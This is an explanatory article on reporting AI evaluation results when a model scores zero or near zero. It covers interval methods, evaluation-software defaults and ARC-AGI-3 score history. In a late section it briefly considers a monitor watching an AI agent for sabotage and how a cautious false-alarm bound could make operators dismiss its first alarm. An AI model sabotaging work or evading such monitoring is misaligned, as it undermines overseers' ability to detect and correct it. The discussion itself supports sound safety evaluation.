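# Reporting evaluation results when a model succeeds never or almost never

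## What does it mean to score zero on a hard evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which an evaluator gives an AI system a set of problems and reports how often it succeeds. Some evaluations cover useful skills such as programming or mathematics, and others cover skills that could do harm, such as breaking into computer networks. On difficult evaluations of either kind, the number of successes is often zero. An older model may solve none of the problems in a new benchmark (a fixed set of problems that many groups use to compare systems), or a new model may fail every attempt at a dangerous task. A score of zero may mean that the system cannot do the task, but it can also occur because the system succeeds only rarely, the set-up is poor or the test is faulty.

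### Success rates and error bars

A task is one problem in an evaluation, together with a rule for deciding whether a system has solved it. An attempt is one run of a model on one task. The grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, applies the rule to the attempt. An agent is a model that acts in many steps, for instance by running commands or making moves in a game. A baseline is a model, agent or method that evaluators compare another one against.

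The observed rate is the share of attempts that succeeded in one particular evaluation. The success rate is the long-run probability that an attempt succeeds, and nobody sees it directly. A fair coin has a success rate of 50% for heads, yet 20 flips may well give 12 heads, an observed rate of 60%. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), evaluators commonly treat each result on a benchmark as a flip of this kind, with an unknown probability of success that they want to estimate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the piece of mathematics behind most error bars.)

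The standard error estimates how much a measured average would vary if the same evaluation were repeated. For an observed rate p over n attempts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so 12 heads in 20 coin flips give a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The most common procedure takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 39% to 81% for the coin.

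Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. For 20 flips of a fair coin, the interval contains 50% whenever the number of heads is from 6 to 14, which happens in 95.9% of repetitions, close to the intended 95%. The 95% describes the procedure over many repetitions. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often misread it as a 95% probability that the particular interval they have contains the true value. The procedure's error bar also shrinks to zero when every attempt fails, a weakness that matters a good deal here.

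### Twenty tasks, no successes

Suppose that a baseline agent attempts 20 tasks, once each, and solves none. This is a zero result, 0 of 20. Twenty tasks is a small but realistic number. Bowyer and colleagues illustrate their argument with a 20-question benchmark of tool use, and they count 15 problems in AIME, a mathematics competition that developers use to test frontier models.

An agent with a 5% success rate has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power 20) of failing all 20 attempts. So more than a third of the time, an agent that can solve such tasks would get the same score as one that cannot. The chance of failing all 20 is 82% at a 1% success rate and about one in a million at a 50% success rate. A score of 0 out of 20 is therefore overwhelming evidence against a 50% success rate but hardly any evidence against a 1% success rate.

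The calculation assumes that the 20 tasks are drawn independently from a large pool of similar tasks. An agent that always solved the same one of the 20 and none of the others would also average 5%, but it could not score zero on that set.

### Four causes of a zero

A model that scores zero may lack the ability, in which case another thousand attempts would also fail. It may have the ability but succeed only rarely, like the 5% agent. Or the evaluators may have failed to elicit the ability, meaning that the prompting, tools, training and compute they used didn't bring out the model's best performance. Finally, the test may have been unable to register a success, for example because the grader rejects correct answers or the software breaks before the agent can finish.

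Each cause needs its own check. More attempts will reveal a rare ability, a better set-up will reveal one that the original set-up failed to elicit, and finding a broken grader requires inspecting the test. Absence of the ability is the hardest of the four to establish because the other three explanations must first become implausible.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has an unusually full public record on all of this. It consists of 135 small turn-based games, called environments, each with several levels. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presented it on 25 March. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions or stated goal, and has to try actions to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37% on the 55 semi-private environments that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test commercial models.

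An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the agent takes, so it is not a share of successes. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for a level at launch as min(1, h/a)², where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is a human baseline. An agent that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level environment, the first level has 1/15 of the weight and the fifth has 5/15. The total score is the average across environments.

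Very different results can therefore produce almost the same score. With five levels per environment, an agent that finished only the first level of three environments, at human efficiency, would score 0.36%. An agent that finished only the first level of all 55, using a little over four times as many actions as a human, would score 0.37%. The launch table lists xAI's Grok-4.20 at 0.00%, but the model may still have finished a level, because a single first level completed with five times the human number of actions would round down to 0.00%. Formulas for proportions require a number of successes and a number of attempts, so they do not apply to this score. They could apply to a count from the same runs, such as the number of environments an agent completed out of 55.

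ARC Prize also changed its scoring rule on 14 April 2026, in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. It replaced the second-best human with the median human as the baseline for each level, and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. One reason was that an unlucky early choice could make it impossible for a player to finish a level in the minimum number of actions. ARC Prize put the effect at about half a percentage point. That is trivial for a strong player but large for a model near zero, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was in third place at launch with 0.25%.

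This test can register a success. At least two people, out of roughly ten who tried, completed every environment without prior training. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a program that replays human solutions to the public environments and scores 100%. However, the test can miss slow successes because ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This may lower scores somewhat, according to the paper.

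Whether poor elicitation explains a zero is harder to settle. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses, the software that feeds a model observations, manages its memory and passes on its actions. On a variant of one environment, TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these. On another environment, BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways. People have completed both environments (6 of 12 players for TR87, 2 of 14 for BP35), so a faulty test is unlikely to explain either zero. The TR87 zero was plainly due to the set-up. The BP35 zero may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it succeeds only rarely, or that it needs a different harness.

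ARC Prize interprets these runs differently. It argues that a score from a hand-built harness partly reflects the designers' intelligence and that such a harness helps little in unfamiliar environments, and it keeps these scores off its official leaderboard. That policy is reasonable for comparing models under equal conditions, but someone who wants to know what a determined user could achieve with the model also needs the 97.1% score.

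The dispute sharpened in July over general settings that no one had designed for the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. When OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, and the public environments are easier than the private ones. But François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers general-purpose settings fair if they are open to all users and testers report settings and cost clearly, according to The Decoder.

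It can also be hard to distinguish an absent ability from a rare one. ARC Prize calculated that an agent choosing its moves at random has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of one environment, ls20. The agent understands nothing about the game, yet its success rate is above zero. It would still fail 20 attempts in a row about 95% of the time.

### How fast a floor can disappear

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero for only a few months.

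| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | original scoring |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | official harness |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | high reasoning effort |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | harness not labelled |

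The July figure for Anthropic's model comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the two September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every provider and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, much as OpenAI had done in July. The 62.7% figure is the better one to compare with the launch scores. The gap between the two harnesses is large, with Astra scoring 17.5% on the Standard harness and 98.0% on the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning effort above none.

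The newest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table that doesn't list the harness used. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so its 100.00% for GPT-6.2 should not be compared directly with the 62.7%. Some new models still score near zero. Inception's Mercury 3 Preview, for example, scored 0.17% on 19 October.

The rise in scores undermines any forecast based on scores at or near zero. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing far more actions than people even once they could finish an environment. By September, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Most of the rise came with new models, so it does not show that the models available in March could already play these games.

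More recent zeros are just as open to interpretation. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test, released by the firm Artificial Analysis on 25 November 2026, in which nine frontier models wrote code to steer a simulated humanoid robot. None of them got any laundry into a washing machine. If Artificial Analysis divided the trials evenly among its ten tasks, as the 90 trials with a dishwasher suggest, the laundry result is 0 of 90. The researchers named grasping as a persistent problem, but the models placed five dishes in the rack over the 90 dishwasher trials, which hints that they can occasionally grasp objects.

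The set-up may also have contributed to the result. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, the robotics group Robocurve changed only the control software around GPT-6 Astra, and the model went from standing three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts to doing so in all 10. This is weak evidence about laundry because the robot and task were different and there were few attempts, but it is a reason to try other control software before concluding that the models cannot do the laundry task.

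## Why does the usual error bar vanish when every attempt fails?

Statisticians call the usual error bar, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the Wald interval. For the baseline that fails all 20 tasks, it runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this would mean that 20 failures prove the agent can never solve such a task. The error comes from one step in the formula's derivation.

### Deriving the Wald interval

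Each attempt scores 1 if it succeeds, with probability θ, and 0 if it fails. The mean score is θ, so a score lies 1 − θ from the mean with probability θ, and θ from it with probability 1 − θ. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore θ(1 − θ)² + (1 − θ)θ² = θ(1 − θ). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, so the observed success rate p has variance θ(1 − θ)/n, and its true standard error is the square root of that.

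When n is large, p is roughly normally distributed (in a bell shape) around θ, by the central limit theorem. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time, so the range p ± 1.96√(θ(1 − θ)/n) contains θ in about 95% of repetitions.

The true success rate θ is unknown, so the Wald interval uses the observed rate p in its place, which gives p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). This makes little difference when the rate is near the middle of the range. The fair coin flipped 20 times has a true standard error of 11.2 percentage points, and the formula gave 11.0 for its 12 heads. For 0 successes in 20 attempts, however, the formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/20), which is zero. The true standard error is 4.9 points for an agent with a 5% success rate and 2.2 points for one with a 1% success rate. Zero would be correct only if the agent could never succeed, which is what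 the evaluator is trying to find out.

The formula estimates the spread of possible results from the observed results, and 20 identical results have no spread. The number of attempts also stops affecting the interval, which is the same for 0 of 3 as for 0 of 3,000, although 3,000 failures are far stronger evidence of a low success rate.

In AI evaluation, the standard reference for this practice is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Evan Miller, of the AI company Anthropic, wrote it at a time when most evaluators reported scores with no error bars at all. He treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger unseen population of questions, and recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score. His general formula also covers partial credit:

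standard error = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. When every score is 0, the average is 0 and so is every term in the sum. In Miller's format, the baseline's entry would read 0.0% (0.0%).

Miller relies on the theorem for evaluations with "a large number of questions" and suggests that new ones contain at least 1,000. That figure comes from a worked example in which an evaluator needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. But even with 1,000 questions, the standard error would still be zero if the model failed them all.

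### How often the interval misses the truth

Suppose the baseline's true success rate is 5%. In 36% of repetitions, all 20 attempts fail and the interval is the single point 0, which excludes 5%. In 64% of repetitions, the agent succeeds between one and four times and the interval contains 5%. In the remaining 0.3%, it succeeds five or more times and the whole interval lies above 5%. The coverage is therefore about 64%, when it should be 95%.

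The same calculation for other success rates shows how quickly the coverage falls near zero.

| True success rate | Chance that all 20 attempts fail | Coverage of the "95%" Wald interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 18% |
| 5% | 36% | 64% |
| 10% | 12% | 88% |
| 20% | 1% | 92% |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 96% |

When the true success rate is 5%, an interval that misses it nearly always lies below it. If the task is dangerous, such an interval makes the model look safer than it is.

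Statisticians have long known about the poor coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called it "chaotic" and wrote that the usual textbook rules for when the interval is safe "cannot be trusted". One common rule requires at least five expected successes and five expected failures. An agent with a 5% success rate meets this rule at 100 attempts, yet the coverage is only 88%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta also noted in *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions* that the interval was still "in near universal use".

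### One success in twenty

A single success gives the error bar some width, but the interval is still poor. For 1 success in 20 attempts, the observed rate is 5% and the estimated standard error is 4.9 points, so the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. It includes negative rates, which are impossible, and 0%, which the success rules out. That one success also moves the upper end from 0% to 14.6%, so a single grading mistake could turn a zero-width interval into a wide one.

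According to Bowyer and colleagues, the lower end can fall below zero only if the observed rate is less than 1/(1 + n/1.96²), where n is the number of attempts. For 20 attempts the threshold is 16.1%, so the lower end is negative after one, two or three successes but not after four. The cut-off in number of successes is almost the same for larger evaluations, because the threshold multiplied by n rises with n but never reaches 1.96², or about 3.84. With 14 or more attempts, three successes always give a negative lower end and four never do.

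Some researchers cut off the negative part and report 0% to 14.6%. This leaves the coverage at 64%, because the true rate can't be negative. A checklist for conference authors, reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), warns against symmetric error bars that run out of range, such as negative error rates. An author who follows it would catch the bar for 1 of 20 but not the one for 0 of 20, which has no width and so stays within range.

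Medicine has the same difficulty with rare side effects. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article in *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, researchers cannot apply the usual approximate methods when a study finds no adverse events. They can when it finds only a few, but the methods are then "neither appropriate nor accurate".

### Bootstrapping, clustering and more seeds

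Like the Wald formula, the bootstrap gives an error bar of zero width when every attempt fails. The bootstrap estimates the spread by simulation. A program draws 20 results at random from the 20 observed ones, putting each back before the next draw, and computes their average. It repeats this thousands of times and measures how much the averages vary. With 1 success in 20 attempts, some samples contain the success several times and others don't contain it, and the middle 95% of the averages runs from 0% to 15%. With no successes, every draw is a failure, so every average is 0 however many times the program repeats the process.

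Clustered standard errors deal with tasks that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so the questions carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the squared standard error:

(1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄), summed over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group

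If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products of their deviations from the mean are mostly positive, and the error bar widens. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found a clustered standard error three times as large as the ordinary one. If every attempt fails, though, each product is 0 × 0, and the clustering correction adds nothing to a standard error that is already zero. If the baseline's 20 tasks came from only five software projects, they would be weaker evidence than 20 unrelated tasks, but the error bar would still be zero.

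More runs don't help either if they all fail. Researchers often repeat an evaluation with several seeds, which are numbers that set a program's random choices, and report the spread between the scores. If the baseline fails all 20 tasks with each of five seeds, every score is 0 and so is the spread. An agent with a 1% success rate on every task would produce this record 37% of the time. The error bar is zero for both the original 20 failures and all 100, even though the 100 are stronger evidence of a low success rate. How much stronger depends on how similar repeated attempts at the same task are.

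The spread between seeds has a second weakness, even in evaluations with plenty of successes, because it leaves out the variance that comes from the choice of questions. Miller separates this variance from the variance caused by randomness in the model's answers. Repeating the same questions measures only the randomness in the answers. In an example where question difficulty varies evenly from 0 to 1, he calculates that even unlimited repetition would remove no more than two-thirds of the score's variance. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

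### Simulated and real benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues tested the interval across the whole range of success rates. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 datasets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated the experiment five times with new random seeds. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less often than their nominal level.

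Coverage near zero is worse than 92.5%, which is an average over all success rates, most of them far from zero. The simulation's design lets us calculate how much of the shortfall comes from collapsed intervals. If all true rates are equally likely, so are all numbers of successes from 0 to n. At 100 questions, about 1% of the datasets therefore contain only failures and another 1% contain only successes. Their intervals have zero width and miss the true rate. Without these datasets, the coverage would be 94.4%, so they account for about three-quarters of the shortfall. At three questions, half of all datasets contain only failures or only successes, so the coverage cannot exceed 50%.

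The usual error bar's average coverage is a poor guide to its coverage for a model that almost never succeeds. With 100 questions and a true success rate of 1%, the error bar contains the true rate about 63% of the time.

Error bars collapse in real results too. The 20-question tool-use benchmark mentioned earlier comes from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. An agent must spell out strings of letters using 26 tools that each type one letter. Some models' Wald intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%. The same happened when Bowyer and colleagues used each model's first attempt at the 2025 AIME II problems, and bootstrap intervals collapsed there as well.

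Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the approximation usually works well enough when its assumptions hold, as they may on a benchmark with thousands of questions. But they argue that better methods (the Wilson interval and Bayesian credible intervals) are as easy to use and perform no worse on large benchmarks. An evaluator who always uses these methods never has to decide whether a benchmark is large enough for the approximation, which is hard to know in advance because it depends on the context.

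The argument for switching is even stronger when the success rate is near zero, because a very large benchmark may still be too small. Whether it is large enough depends on the expected number of successes, nθ. If nθ is 1, the agent fails every attempt about 37% of the time, whether it makes 100 attempts at a success rate of 1% or 10,000 attempts at a success rate of 0.01%. When every attempt fails, the Wald interval has zero width.

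### What evaluation software reports

Most evaluators don't compute standard errors by hand, so the defaults in their software matter. Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of its built-in graders report accuracy and `stderr()`, which UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* defines as the standard error from the central limit theorem. Both numbers are 0 for the baseline.

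Several of the alternatives Inspect offers fail in the same way. `bootstrap_stderr()` resamples the 20 zeros 1,000 times and gives 0. `ci()` computes a confidence interval with a larger multiplier for small samples, about 2.09 instead of 1.96 for 20 attempts. Because the standard error it multiplies is zero, the interval has zero width, even though the documentation describes it as "remaining honest" for small samples.

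The exception is `ci_wilson()`, which gives an interval with a positive width even when every attempt fails. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends it over `ci()` for right-or-wrong scores, especially with small samples or rates near 0 or 1. The user has to ask for it. When tasks come in groups, it normally reduces the effective number of attempts to allow for similarity within groups, but it cannot estimate that similarity when the observed rate is exactly 0, so it uses the full number of attempts. The baseline's 20 tasks would count as 20 independent ones even if they came from five projects.

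EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains another widely used tool, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. Its *Metrics* source code divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n, which again gives 0 for the baseline. For statistics other than the average, such as the median, the harness uses the bootstrap. According to a comment in the code, this estimate is slightly biased, but that shouldn't matter because "our samples are pretty big usually anyways".

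If a user sets the number of bootstrap repetitions to zero, the harness computes no standard error, even for averages. For an all-zero record, a blank is better than a standard error of zero, which looks like a measurement.

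## What success rates are still plausible after no successes?

A better method than the Wald interval is to calculate, for each possible success rate, how often an agent with that rate would fail all 20 tasks. That happens 36% of the time at a success rate of 5%, but only about 1% of the time at 20%. At some rate between these two, 20 failures become too unlikely to accept, and the conventional cutoff is a 5% chance.

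### The exact bound and the rule of three

An agent with success rate θ fails a single attempt with probability 1 − θ. If its attempts are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The upper bound U is the rate at which this probability equals 0.05:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the baseline, 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861, so the upper bound is 13.9%. An agent with any higher success rate would fail all 20 tasks less than 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives it for a detector of AI-written text that raises no false alarms on human documents.

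Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is close to 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. It always overestimates U, and with one or two attempts it gives a rate above 100%.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
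| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical authors discussed the rule as early as 1975, nobody knows who devised it, and drug regulators now require it for side effects that no trial participant has had. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to later work by Louis (1981) and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* for doctors, and their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality.

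The 95% again describes the procedure, so an evaluator who always computes the bound this way will set it too low in at most 5% of repetitions. *Two Conformal Constructions* adds that the evaluator must fix the number of attempts before seeing any results, and that the attempts must be independent. They may not be independent if several test documents share an author or come from related prompts.

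The shortcut for any confidence level is −ln(α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of error. For 0 of 20, the exact bound is 10.9% at 90% confidence and 20.6% at 99%.

An evaluator who reports several zeros may want all the bounds to hold at once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) gives ln(M/α)/n as a simple, cautious bound for M zeros together. Suppose a model scores 0 of 20 in each of ten evaluations. At 95% confidence, the exact version of the formula gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the success rate in a single evaluation, but 23.3% if the bound must hold for all ten at once.

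### One-sided and two-sided limits

The 13.9% bound is one-sided, because the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of setting the upper limit too low and sets no lower limit. A two-sided 95% interval splits that 5% equally, allowing a 2.5% chance that the upper end is too low and a 2.5% chance that the lower end is too high. The standard two-sided version is the Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. After no successes, its lower end is 0 and its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n) (*Scoring What Matters*, 2026), which is 16.8% for the baseline.

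So both 13.9% and 16.8% are correct "95%" limits for the same 20 failures. The matching shortcut for the two-sided limit is 3.7/n. The two limits are sometimes confused, even in print. For example, *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a medical paper, describes its limits as two-sided 95% bounds but computes them as 3/n, the shortcut for the one-sided limit. The two-sided limit is about a fifth higher, so readers can't compare limits from different reports unless they know which kind each report gives.

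The evaluator has to choose the procedure before seeing the results, even if the lower 2.5% seems wasted after a zero because a lower limit of 0 cannot be too high. Suppose she gives two-sided intervals for ordinary results and switches to the one-sided bound whenever a model scores zero. If the true success rate is 14%, her intervals will miss it 4.9% of the time because all 20 attempts fail, and another 1.5% of the time because the model succeeds seven or more times. The coverage is then 93.6% instead of 95%. She can avoid this small loss by deciding in advance which kind of limit to report.

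The lower limit of the interval stays at 0 until the model succeeds at least once, although further failures can reduce the upper limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied the Clopper–Pearson interval to answers sampled from a language model and, in one setting, found no harmful answers, so the lower limit was 0.

### Wilson and Bayesian intervals for 0 of 20

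The Wilson interval also uses the normal approximation, but it avoids the Wald interval's flaw by computing the standard error from each candidate rate θ, as √(θ(1 − θ)/n), rather than from the observed rate. It includes θ if the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of θ. When the observed rate is 0, the largest θ included is 1.96²/(n + 1.96²), which is 3.84/23.84, or 16.1%, for the baseline.

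A 95% credible interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics, is a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true success rate. People often think a confidence interval means this. The evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible success rates before the test. She multiplies the prior at each rate by the probability of the observed results at that rate, then rescales the product so that it adds up to 1. The result is the posterior, and a 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of its probability.

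The usual priors for a success rate are beta distributions. A Beta(a, b) prior has density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1), and after n failures it becomes Beta(a, b + n). The uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). After the baseline's 20 failures the posterior is Beta(1, 21), and the probability that the rate exceeds u is (1 − u)²¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of u = 13.3%, the same as the exact bound for 21 failures. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 1, and its 95% upper limit is only 9.0%.

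| Method | Range for 0 of 20 | Chance of 0 of 20 if the true rate is at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided | 0 to 13.9% | 5.0% |
| Rule of three | 0 to 15% | 3.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | 0 to 16.8% | 2.5% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 0 to 16.1% | 3.0% |
| Uniform prior, highest-density | 0 to 13.3% | 5.8% |
| Uniform prior, equal-tailed | 0.1% to 16.1% | 3.0% |
| Jeffreys prior, highest-density | 0 to 9.0% | 15.0% |
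| Jeffreys prior, equal-tailed | 0.002% to 11.7% | 8.4% |

The last column puts all the methods on one scale. The Jeffreys limit of 9.0% stands out because an agent with that success rate would fail all 20 tasks 15% of the time. Someone who accepts the Jeffreys prior can defend the limit as a statement of belief, but it falls below the true rate too often to serve as a safety bound. The Wilson method has a similar weakness if the evaluator uses a one-sided limit. The multiplier then falls from 1.96 to 1.645, which lowers the limit to 11.9%, and an agent with that success rate would fail all 20 tasks 7.9% of the time.

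The table can also mislead readers because an equal-tailed interval always excludes zero. Such an interval cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end of the posterior. After no successes, the posterior is highest at 0 and falls steadily from there, so the lower cut removes the most plausible rates. With a uniform prior, the interval runs from 0.12% to 16.1%, and it would still exclude zero after a million failures. The exclusion follows from how the interval is cut, so it isn't evidence that the model can sometimes do the task.

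The highest-density interval avoids this because it consists of the most plausible rates that together hold 95% of the probability. Here it runs from 0 to 13.3%. The code that Bowyer and colleagues give for a single model returns the equal-tailed interval, so an evaluator who copies it for a zero result should replace the line that computes the interval.

Even the highest-density interval cannot show whether the success rate is exactly zero, because a uniform or Jeffreys prior is continuous and assigns no probability to any single value. An evaluator who thinks the ability may be absent has to give that possibility its own share of the prior. Suppose she gives it 50%. If she spreads the other half uniformly over all success rates, 20 failures raise the probability of absence to 95%. If she puts the other half on a success rate of 1%, the same failures raise it only to 55%. Her conclusion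 therefore depends almost entirely on the success rates she expected from an agent that has the ability.

### The dispute over priors

After zero successes, the plausible range of success rates depends heavily on the prior. This is true even of priors like the uniform and the Jeffreys, which are called noninformative because they are supposed to have little effect on the result. The two give nearly the same interval for 10 successes in 20 attempts. But for 20 failures, Winkler and colleagues varied the prior from the uniform towards ones with more and more weight near 0% and 100%, and the 95% upper limit on the success rate fell from 13.3% to arbitrarily close to zero. They argue that when respectable default priors disagree this much, nobody can call the analysis objective.

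Winkler and colleagues also consider the default priors unrealistic, since a symmetric prior gives a 50% chance that the event happens more often than not. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before an X-ray. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients given the new one have none. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. They instead chose a prior with an average of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the 95% upper limit was 0.11%.

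Some researchers agree that the default priors are not interchangeable but still prefer one. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, support the uniform prior among the noninformative candidates. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics when a detector counts no events, and so turned to Bayesian methods.

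Bowyer and colleagues defend the uniform prior for a different reason. They want the benchmark results alone to determine the error bar. An informative prior can narrow the error bar, but the narrower bar is reliable only if the prior is right, and evaluators seldom have trustworthy information on which to base one. An informative prior may also look arbitrary to anyone who does not share it.

The objection is especially strong for dangerous capabilities. Suppose that a developer tests a model on 20 dangerous tasks, sees no successes and adopts a Beta(1, 80) prior because earlier models were harmless. The 95% limit is then 3.0%, the same as a uniform prior would give after 0 successes in 99 tasks. The prior is therefore equivalent to 79 additional failures that nobody observed. It might be justified, for instance by a long record of similar models on similar tasks, but the developer would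 have to publish that record and explain why a newer and probably stronger model should resemble the old ones. The contrast agent example has the same problem, because its low limit depends on the new contrast agent resembling the old one.

Winkler and colleagues are right that default priors are not neutral, and a developer deciding what to do next should use everything it knows. But readers of a published evaluation have different beliefs, and some may have reason to distrust the developer's. Reporting an exact bound and the number of attempts lets each reader apply their own prior. The developer can also report a second bound based on an informative prior and justify that prior.

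### When a cautious bound backfires

An upper bound on the rate of a harmful event can make another calculation less cautious, even though the bound seems cautious on its own. Winkler and colleagues faced this problem when Casey, Smith's newborn daughter, became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 newborn in 250,000. The chance that Casey had it depended on the test's false-positive rate, and the test had given no false positives among those 13,000 babies.

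If the false-positive rate were really zero, she would certainly have the disorder. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, calculated that a rate of 1 in 13,000 would lower the probability to 4.9%. The rule of three gives a rate of 3 in 13,000, which lowers it to about 2%. A higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder, so this seemingly cautious bound understated the danger to the child. With a prior based on medical advice, their average estimate of the rate was 1 in 14,000, and the probability that she had the disorder was 5.3%.

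The same reversal could happen with a monitor that watches an AI agent for sabotage and has never raised a false alarm. If the operators assume the highest plausible false-alarm rate, they will be too quick to dismiss the first alarm.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule of three becomes increasingly pessimistic when analysts combine several probabilities. Consider a cyberattack with two independent stages, and a model that scores 0 of 20 on each. Multiplying the two upper bounds gives 13.9% × 13.9%, or 1.9%, for the whole attack. But if both rates really were 13.9%, the chance of failing all 40 attempts would be 0.25%, far below the intended 5%. Applying the 5% threshold to all 40 failures together gives an upper bound of 0.5% for the whole attack. Raw counts or a full posterior are therefore more useful than a bound alone when a result will feed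 into a larger risk model.

### A single best estimate and the first success

Some calculations need a single estimate of the success rate. The observed rate, 0%, fairly summarizes the 20 failures and is the rate that makes them most likely. It is too confident as a forecast of the next attempt, because it implies that the agent will never succeed.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession gives 1/(n + 2) instead. This is the mean of the posterior under a uniform prior, and for the baseline it is 1/22, or 4.5%. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/(n + 1), or 2.4%. Both estimates depend on the choice of prior. Laplace's estimate is also 14% after 5 failures but 0.3% after 300, so a model with no successes on a short test would rank above one with no successes on a long test. Reporting 0 of 20 with an upper bound describes the results better. An estimate such as Laplace's should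 appear only where a calculation needs it, with the prior stated.

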